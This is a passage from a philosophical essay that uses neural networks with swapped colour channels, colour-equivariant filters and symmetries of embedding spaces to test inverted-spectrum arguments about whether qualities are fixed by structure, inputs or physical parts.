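Suppose the engineer starts from the old weights and retrains the network on swapped photographs with the correct labels. The network could recover in two ways. The first layer could change from W to WP⁻¹, which would undo the swap. Or the first layer could stay the same while later layers learned new labels for the internal states it now produces.

The network's answers may not reveal which has happened. In a simple network with two layers and no other operations, the output is VWx, where V contains the second layer's weights. If W is a 3 × 3 matrix with an inverse, the second layer can correct for the swap on its own by changing to VWP⁻¹W⁻¹:

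(VWP⁻¹W⁻¹)(WPx) = VWx.

An early correction gives exactly the same output. To tell them apart, the engineer has to look inside.

| Where the correction happens | First-layer weights after retraining | Early response to a swapped photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Early | close to WP⁻¹ | like the old network's response to the ordinary photograph |
| Late | close to W | like the old network's response to the swapped photograph |

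Another test is to join the retrained network's early layers to the old network's later layers. If the early layers have undone the swap, the combined network will classify swapped photographs correctly.

Researchers don't seem to have run these tests after a plain channel swap, and the result is hard to predict. An early correction needs changes to relatively few weights, since only 9,408 of ResNet-34's roughly 21 million weights are in its first layer. But gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the errors fastest, and does not minimise the number of weights changed. Consider a unit with weights (1, −1, 0), which responds to red minus green. To undo a red–green swap, its weights must become (−1, 1, 0), and the straight path there passes through (0, 0, 0), where the unit responds to nothing. If another unit already has the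 weights (−1, 1, 0), it may be easier for the next layer to exchange the roles of the two units.

There is some evidence that a late correction is feasible. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) matched a channel swap in the pixels to a distance-preserving transformation of the features an image encoder computed from them. If the match is close, a layer added after the encoder could undo the swap without changing the encoder. The layer could not do this if the network's features ignored colour. Kihara and colleagues found that many channels in the first layer of their standard network varied with hue, but very few did in a version trained to imitate a network that learned from a brightness-change sensor.

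People who wear colour-rotating goggles are a rough comparison. In the experiment by Grush and colleagues, two men spent time each day building things from coloured blocks, following instructions that used the blocks' real colours. This gave them feedback somewhat like a network's training labels. But they kept translating colour words, and tomatoes still looked blue, which resembles a late correction more than an early one. The return of colour constancy suggests that earlier processing also changed, but not in a way that swapped the colours back.

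Grush and colleagues point out that the goggles changed which retinal cells each surface stimulated but preserved almost everything else about how colours behave. They think which cells are stimulated is the best candidate for what determines apparent colour. If they are right, the men were like a network retrained with its first layer frozen. But the experiment was only a short pilot study, whereas an engineer can retrain a network on millions of labelled pictures and let every weight change.

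People adapt to a tint, as the wearers of red glasses did in *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color*. A trained network with fixed weights and normalisation constants can't adapt this way. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) reports that incorrect white balance, which tints a photograph, lowered classifiers' accuracy by about 10% in most cases. Rescaling each channel can remove a simple tint but can't undo a swap, because it doesn't move values between channels.

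The engineer's tests would show where a network had corrected the swap, but they would not answer Dennett's objection to the overnight inversion. Suppose the network's internal states return to normal at the twelfth layer. If the network had qualities, red and green would still be exchanged if those qualities belonged to the third layer, but back to normal if they belonged to the twentieth. Knowing all the weights does not tell us which layer the qualities would belong to.

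### Training from scratch on swapped data

Locke's inversion is present from birth, so its closest counterpart is a network that has only ever received swapped photographs. Suppose network A learns from ordinary photographs, starting with first-layer weights W, and network B learns from the same photographs with their channels swapped, starting with first-layer weights WP⁻¹. All their other weights start out equal. By the equation for swapped weights, both networks initially give the same answers and make the same errors.

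Gradient descent then changes the first-layer weights in proportion to an error signal δ multiplied by the input. For network A, the change is −ηδxᵀ, where η is the learning rate and xᵀ is the input written as a row. For network B, it is −ηδ(Px)ᵀ, which equals −ηδxᵀP⁻¹ because the transpose of a reordering matrix is its inverse. Network B's new weights are therefore

WP⁻¹ − ηδxᵀP⁻¹ = (W − ηδxᵀ)P⁻¹.

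These are network A's new weights with the columns reordered. The other layers receive the same numbers in both networks, so their weights change in the same way. This holds at every later step, so at the end of training the two networks differ only in which column of first-layer weights goes with which channel.

The match is exact, apart from rounding, only under certain conditions:

- Both networks must receive the same pictures in the same order, with the same random crops and other alterations.
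- Normalisation constants must move with their channels. So must any alteration that treats channels differently, such as mixing in a greyscale copy that gives most weight to green.
- The training method must treat the channels alike. Plain gradient descent does, and so does Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

Adam's separate step sizes would matter if the colours changed by some other rotation. For a gradient of (1, 0), Adam's first step has roughly the direction (1, 0). Rotating the gradient by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), but the step becomes roughly (1, 1), which is longer than the original and so can't be a rotated copy of it. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that, among transformations that preserve lengths and angles, only those that reorder the coordinates or reverse their signs change Adam's steps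 in the same way as the gradient. Turning the colour cube by 120° about its line of greys reorders the channels, so Adam's steps are reordered in the same way. A 90° turn about that line mixes the channels, so two networks trained with Adam could end up different.

In practice, programs usually draw the starting weights at random, independently and from the same distribution for every channel, rather than reordering them to match the data. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) lists this as the condition under which Adam treats reordered inputs alike in fully connected networks, and the same reasoning covers the channels of an image network. Any set of starting weights is then as likely as its reordered version, so neither channel order has an advantage on average, though two particular networks may differ.

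Dwarakanath and colleagues used this fact to look for programming errors, treating results that depended strongly on channel order as a sign of a bug. To check the method, they trained several kinds of network from scratch on all six orders, without reordering the starting weights. The test losses, a measure of error, stayed close together overall, but some networks were much less consistent than others. On one set of pictures, the largest standard deviation across the six orders at any point in training was 0.1 for VGGNet and 4.8 for a ResNet.

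Equal success with swapped channels doesn't show that a network's colour space is symmetrical either. The derivation works however unevenly colours occur in the photographs and however irregular the resulting colour space is. Training on swapped data gives network B the same internal structure as network A, and each scene produces the same internal states in both, so a lifelong swap at the input doesn't invert those states.

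This adds some support to the view that people born with exchanged cone pigments see red and green as others do. The comparison fails if the brain uses a built-in marker to identify each type of cone. The corresponding network would start with weights that already favoured particular channels, for example because an engineer had copied its first layer from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Training could then correct for the swap either early or late, as it can in a retrained network. The brain also has no labelled photographs to learn from, and nobody knows whether it learns by anything like gradient descent.

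## Symmetries in learned embedding spaces

Swapping a network's colour channels changes which lights produce which internal states, but it doesn't show whether those states could be exchanged without changing the relations between them. That depends on the network's embedding space, where each input is a point given by a list of numbers. If some points could be exchanged in this way, those relations would not determine which of the network's qualities, if it had any, was which.

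### Rotating, renumbering and exchanging

Researchers use the word "symmetry" for three different operations on an embedding space. The differences are easier to see in a small example, a table X with a row for each of four colours and a column for each neuron.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −1 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | −1 |

The inner product of two rows of X is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The matrix of all inner products, G = XXᵀ, determines every distance, because the squared distance between items i and j is G(i, i) + G(j, j) − 2G(i, j).

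Rotating or reflecting all the points together replaces X with XQ, where QQᵀ is the identity matrix. G stays the same because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The distances between colours also stay the same. For example, a quarter-turn can move blue to (1, 0), where red used to be, but blue is still √2 from red and 3 from yellow.

Renumbering the neurons reorders the columns of X. If each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing connections, the network still computes the same function.

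Exchanging items reorders the rows, and the exchange is a symmetry when PGPᵀ = G, where P is the matrix that reorders them. Exchanging red and green is a symmetry because both are √5 from yellow and √2 from blue, but exchanging yellow and blue is not, because yellow is √5 from red and blue is √2 from red.

We can rotate or renumber any embedding space, however irregular, since this only changes how we write the points down. The argument from symmetry requires an exchange of items. An exchange preserves G exactly when some Q moves every point to the position of the point it is exchanged with, so that PX = XQ. For red and green, this Q reverses the sign of neuron 1. Infinitely many other rotations also leave G unchanged, but each moves at least one point to a position that no point occupied before. Every embedding space has infinitely many rotations, so we cannot use their existence to decide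 whether its qualities would be indeterminate.

### Networks that treat hues alike

Engineers sometimes build a symmetry into a network. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) represents colours as points in a cube of red, green and blue values. Shifting every hue by the same angle rotates the cube about its diagonal of greys. The network's first layer holds n copies of each filter (a set of weights), each rotated 360/n degrees from the last.

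With n = 3, the copies of a filter might have the weights (2, −1, 0), (0, 2, −1) and (−1, 0, 2). An orange pixel (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) produces the responses 1.3, 0.9 and −0.7. Shifting its hue by a third of a turn gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), a bluish green, and the responses become −0.7, 1.3 and 0.9, which are the same three numbers moved round by one place.

If the later layers also treat the copies alike, a third of a turn preserves every distance among the colours while sending red to green, green to blue and blue to red. This is an exact symmetry, but it is not Palmer's red–green reversal, which is a reflection, and a design that guarantees rotations need not guarantee reflections. Designs with smaller steps can also include rotations that take colours outside the range a screen can show. A half-turn, for example, sends pure red, (1, 0, 0), to (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which has a negative amount of red.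 The set of colours that the network can receive therefore lacks this symmetry, even though the filters have it.

Networks are usually designed with hue symmetry for practical reasons. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) compared hue-symmetrical networks with an ordinary one on handwritten digits in shifted hues, and found that the symmetrical networks' advantage grew as the number of training examples fell.

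If a later layer averages the three copies, the orange pixel and the bluish green one both give 0.5, so the layers above receive the same value for both. The averaging merges the colours, although the result resembles the folding that Rosenthal predicts for symmetrical quality spaces. The layer below is just as symmetrical and keeps the colours separate.

Training on pictures with randomly shuffled colour channels produces a symmetry less reliably. If the task is to name objects, the network can succeed by ignoring hue and representing different hues alike. If the task requires hue, the random starting weights may leave one network with slightly more distinct reds and another with slightly more distinct greens. The symmetry would then hold on average across many networks, but not exactly in any one of them.

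### Circles of months and chords

Symmetrical data can also produce a symmetrical space that nobody designed. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied how often words appear near each other compared with chance. For two months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January appears near February about as often as November appears near December. Karkada and colleagues prove that if it depended only on that distance, a simple word-embedding model would arrange the months evenly around circles. They found such circles in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models, and cite earlier work that found circles for weekdays and hues.

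A perfectly even circle of 12 months has 24 symmetries (12 rotations and 12 reflections). Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how close real text comes to this symmetry. They replaced the figure for each pair of months with the average for all pairs equally far apart in the year. The averages accounted for 87% of the variation in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. On the main circle, neighbouring months were typically 31° apart, compared with 30° for perfect spacing. The remaining 13% of the variation must include both sampling noise and real differences between months.

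Storan and colleagues describe a set like the months as "a group that has forgotten its identity element". The statistics fix the intervals between months, but if the months form a perfectly even circle, any of its points could be January.

Their result for music comes closer to an inversion. They counted which of the 24 major and minor chords occur near one another in 371 Bach chorales. Averaging over transpositions, which move every chord up or down by the same interval, kept 83.0% of the variation. Also averaging over inversions, which exchange major chords with minor ones, kept 82.2%. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. Major and minor chords sound very different to most listeners, yet this pattern hardly distinguishes them. However, the measure corrects for how common each chord is, and that might distinguish the two sets.

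Real text also contains accidents that single out particular months. For example, "May" is an auxiliary verb as well as a month, which disturbs its place on the circle. When Karkada and colleagues gave a language model enough context to show that "May" meant the month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer. So whether the model's space counts as symmetrical depends on the layer.

Relations to other words can support a symmetry as well as break it. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics linking months to each other, and the circle of months still appeared, because words such as "ski" and "beach" are tied to times of year. If these seasonal words were spread evenly over the year, we could rotate them and the months together and preserve every relation, but we couldn't if they cluster around Christmas.

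The circle of hues in a language model is weak evidence of symmetry, because points can lie on a circle without being evenly spaced. GPT-4's success at matching people's colours without labels would have been very unlikely if its hues were spaced exactly evenly around a circle.

### Addition on a circle

Arithmetic gives a more exact example of how a rule can remove symmetries. The numbers 0 to 4 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with addition wrapping around so that 3 + 4 = 2. Five rotations and five reflections preserve all the distances between the numbers.

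Suppose a mapping σ must also preserve sums, so that σ(a + b) = σ(a) + σ(b). Since 0 + 0 = 0, σ(0) must equal its own double, so σ(0) = 0. This excludes every rotation except the trivial one, and every reflection except the one that keeps 0 in place and swaps 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Two of the ten mappings remain. With 113 numbers, two of 226 remain.

A rule for picking the larger of two numbers removes the last reflection, which sends 1 to 4 and 2 to 3. The larger of 1 and 2 is 2, which the reflection sends to 3, but the larger of their images, 4 and 3, is 4.

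This reasoning assumes that a number keeps the same label whether it appears in a question or as an answer. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, dropped that assumption. They trained small networks to do arithmetic with 113 numbers in two artificial languages that shared no symbols, and never gave the networks a translation. Questions and answers also used separate symbols. They then counted the ways to relabel the numbers in one language that keep all its equations true.

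Addition still holds if each number x in a question is relabelled kx + δ and each answer x is relabelled kx + 2δ. With k = 1 and δ = 1, for example, 1 + 1 = 2 becomes 2 + 2 = 4. The 112 choices of k and 113 choices of δ give 12,656 relabellings.

| Tasks in training | Relabellings that keep every equation true | Answers that no relabelling moves |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | none |
| Addition, taught as two separate tasks | 12,656 | none |
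| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0 |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 |
| Addition and picking the larger number | 1 | all |

The networks' internal states followed this pattern. Riemenschneider and Frank compared the states for the same answer in the two languages, using a measure that is 1 when two states point in the same direction and about 0 when their directions are unrelated. Networks that learned only addition averaged 0.015, even though both languages used nearly the same few dimensions. Networks that also learned to pick the larger number averaged 0.843. Learning subtraction aligned the states for zero but not for the other numbers, as expected from the table. When the researchers taught a network a further property of the numbers in one language, that property carried over to the other language much better for answers whose states were aligned.

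The two languages are a little like Nonvert and Invert inside one network. Each works perfectly, and we can't tell from correct answers which state in one language corresponds to which state in the other. But the low score doesn't prove that the network had learned one of the 12,656 relabellings, because, as Riemenschneider and Frank point out, the two languages need not be related by any of them.

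### How symmetries break

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues prove in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) that almost every way of distributing data over a smooth space leaves no exact symmetry except the trivial one. In their example, data cover a sphere evenly, so every rotation preserves both the distances and the density of the data. Adding a small cluster at one point leaves only rotations about the axis through it and reflections that keep it in place. A second, smaller cluster away from that axis leaves a single reflection, and a third cluster removes that too.

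Some training methods favour symmetry instead. Contrastive training pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart, and Syrota and colleagues note that this tends to spread points evenly over a sphere. If colours behaved like this, more successful training would bring the space closer to having many symmetries.

The theorem gives a defender of structural individuation only limited help. The clusters can be arbitrarily small, so a space without exact symmetries can still have a very close approximate one. The clusters also break the symmetry by making some points more common than others, without changing any distance. On Clark's and Rosenthal's accounts, red's position does not include how often someone sees red. Uneven data help these accounts only if they also change the distances, for example by leading a network to separate common shades more finely.

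Links to inputs break symmetries much more decisively, as they do for people, and so do links to outputs. Even if a network's hue states form a perfect circle, the output for "tomato" gives one of them more weight than its neighbours. Inverted Earth raised the same question of whether such links are part of a quality's position.

### Translating between text-embedding spaces

A text encoder turns a sentence into a list of several hundred numbers. Encoders from different developers produce lists that we can't compare directly. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that a computer can learn to translate between two encoders without knowing any sentence's list in both. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator to meet three main demands:

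- A second network should be unable to tell translated lists from real ones.
- Translating a list there and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve how similar the texts are to one another.

Across 20 translations among five encoders, the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the correct one for 82% to 100% of the texts, depending on the pair of encoders. When one encoder was CLIP, which had also learned from images, the range was about 0% to 72%.

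The method often failed to converge. With a fixed amount of training, 14 of 15 attempts reached 80% accuracy for two related encoders, but only 3 of 15 did for unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several attempts for each pair.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the translator with a nearly rigid rotation. The program groups each encoder's texts into about 20 clusters, then looks for the pairing of clusters that best matches the two tables of similarities. It repeats this 30 times and uses the pairings to estimate a rotation, which it then refines. It found the right text 96–100% of the time and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. A later method, in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), was almost perfect on all ten encoder pairs tested, while vec2vec performed at or near chance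 on five of them.

These successes count against large symmetries, since a translation that exchanged two big symmetrical groups of texts would have fitted as well as the correct one. Failed attempts don't show that such symmetries exist, since the search may have stopped too early. Dar found that even poor runs got about 90% right, which is far too accurate for two large groups to have been exchanged. Jha and colleagues also tried Gromov–Wasserstein matching on unrelated encoders, and it did little better than chance even with the same texts on both sides. The later methods show, however, that the similarities contain enough information to find the match.

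Small symmetries are harder to exclude. A translator could reach 98% accuracy while getting 160 of the 8,192 texts wrong, and those might include every sentence about red and green. Twenty clusters are also too coarse to separate hues. But a single rotation moves the whole space. If sentences about tomatoes and lawns share directions with sentences about red and green, placing the first group correctly also places the second correctly. So the colour words alone could have a symmetry that the full space lacks.

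### A test for a real model

Someone could look for approximate colour symmetries in an image encoder directly:

1. Make patches of many colours, including all six channel orders of each one. Every reordering of the channels then sends each patch to another patch in the set.
2. Show each colour to the encoder in many shapes, sizes and positions. Split the pictures at random into two halves, average the responses in each half at one layer, and compute two tables of distances, D and D′.
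3. For each mapping f of the colours onto themselves, compute the mismatch m(f), which is the sum of [D(i, j) − D′(f(i), f(j))]² over all pairs.
4. Compare it with the mismatch of the identity mapping, m₀, which comes from noise, and with the average mismatch of random relabellings, m₁:

   score(f) = (m(f) − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

5. Repeat this for each layer and for several separately trained copies of the encoder.

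A mapping that scores near 0 fits about as well as the correct labels, and one that scores near 1 fits no better than a random relabelling. In the four-colour example, which has no noise, swapping red and green scores 0. Swapping yellow and blue gives a mismatch of 2.70, compared with an average of 3.57 over all 24 relabellings, so it scores 0.76.

The comparison with random relabellings follows Storan and colleagues. It shows whether a low score is surprising, but not whether the asymmetry is small enough to be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between encoders. To test that, as with groups of people, the experimenter should compare m(f) with the mismatch between two separately trained encoders with correctly labelled colours.

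The experimenter also needs to find symmetries that nobody thought to list. Dar's method for pairing clusters could also work for patches. The program would match D to D′ without labels from many random starts, and the experimenter would keep every matching whose mismatch is close to m₀.

Two control networks would help. A network with built-in hue symmetry should score about 0 for a hue rotation of a third of a turn at the layers that keep the hues separate. A network that ignores hue will seem to have every hue symmetry, because it maps all hues to the same point and exchanging them changes nothing. Before trusting a low score, the experimenter should therefore check that the colours are farther apart than noise alone would put them.

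The choice of distance is harder to settle. Four points at the corners of a square have eight symmetries. If we double one neuron's scale so that one diagonal becomes twice as long, only four remain. The network's outputs don't change if the next layer halves its weights for that neuron. So two networks that always produce the same outputs can have different symmetries, at least if we measure ordinary distances between their internal states.

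Syrota and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance between two internal states along the shortest path between the corresponding inputs that passes only through possible inputs. Under their assumptions, every model of the same data then has the same distances. This is useful for translation, but it would be a poor measure of a machine's own qualities, because the structure would belong to the data and could not vary between models. A defender of structural individuation might do better to measure distance by how reliably the later layers distinguish two states. That is closer to Rosenthal's just noticeable differences, and rescaling a neuron doesn't affect it if the next layer compensates.

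### Two copies that differ by a symmetry

If the test finds an exact symmetry, as in the network with three copies of each filter, we can use it to build the machine equivalent of Nonvert and Invert. Machine A is the original network. In machine B, we move the camera's colour channels round by one place, and the output layer reads the neurons in a correspondingly shifted order.

Let W be the first layer's weights, V the output weights, C the shift of the channels and S the shift of the neurons. The design guarantees that WC = SW. For a pixel x, machine B therefore computes

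VS⁻¹(WCx) = VS⁻¹SWx = VWx,

which is what machine A computes. The orange pixel produces 1.3, 0.9 and −0.7 in A's three neurons and −0.7, 1.3 and 0.9 in B's, but both machines give the same answer. All the distances among their colours are the same too.

If the machines had qualities, how would the quality a tomato produces in A compare with the one it produces in B? At least four answers are possible.

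| Verdict | Tomatoes and limes within one machine | A tomato in A and in B |
|---|---|---|
| Relations leave it indeterminate | two qualities, with no fact about which is red | no fact about whether they match |
| Symmetrical positions hold one quality | the same quality | the same quality |
| Inputs settle it | two qualities | the same quality |
| Physical parts settle it | two qualities | different qualities |

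No output or distance can decide between these verdicts, since both are the same in A and B.

If we individuate qualities strictly by structure, the result is indeterminacy. Structuralism is false of this space by Kleiner's criterion, but a structuralist can still use weak discernibility to say that there are two qualities. Indeterminacy is easier to accept for a machine than for a person because we have no idea what the machine's colours look like, if they look like anything, so it doesn't seem to leave anything out. If the machine did have experiences, indeterminacy would be as hard to accept in its case as in ours.

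The one-quality verdict meets the same objection as Rosenthal's folding argument, since the machine can tell tomatoes from limes.

Rosenthal's appeal to perceptual role instead supports the view that inputs settle the matter. His method doesn't depend on language, since he says experimenters can use it on animals trained to respond differently to different stimuli. An experimenter could test an image classifier in much the same way, though a classifier that passed might still lack mental qualities.

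The answer is less clear for a language model, whose inputs are pieces of text. In the arithmetic networks of Riemenschneider and Frank, the same number has a different symbol in each language. If the symbols determine which quality a state has, the two languages can't share any qualities. If the number a symbol stands for determines the quality instead, something outside the network has to supply that number, at least when the only task is addition.

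The physical verdict faces a difficulty specific to these machines. Since WC = SW, machine B's first layer has the same rows of weights as machine A's in a different order, and its output weights are reordered to match. So B is A with its neurons renumbered, and an engineer couldn't tell their unlabelled wiring diagrams apart. The machines differ only in which physical part of the computer holds which number. But computers routinely move numbers between memory locations while a program runs, and it would be strange if this swapped red and green.

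All three neurons in this network are of the same kind, so a defender of the physical verdict can't use the kind of part, instead of its location, to determine which state is red. That approach works better for brains, where the cells that carry signals for red might differ chemically from those that carry signals for green.
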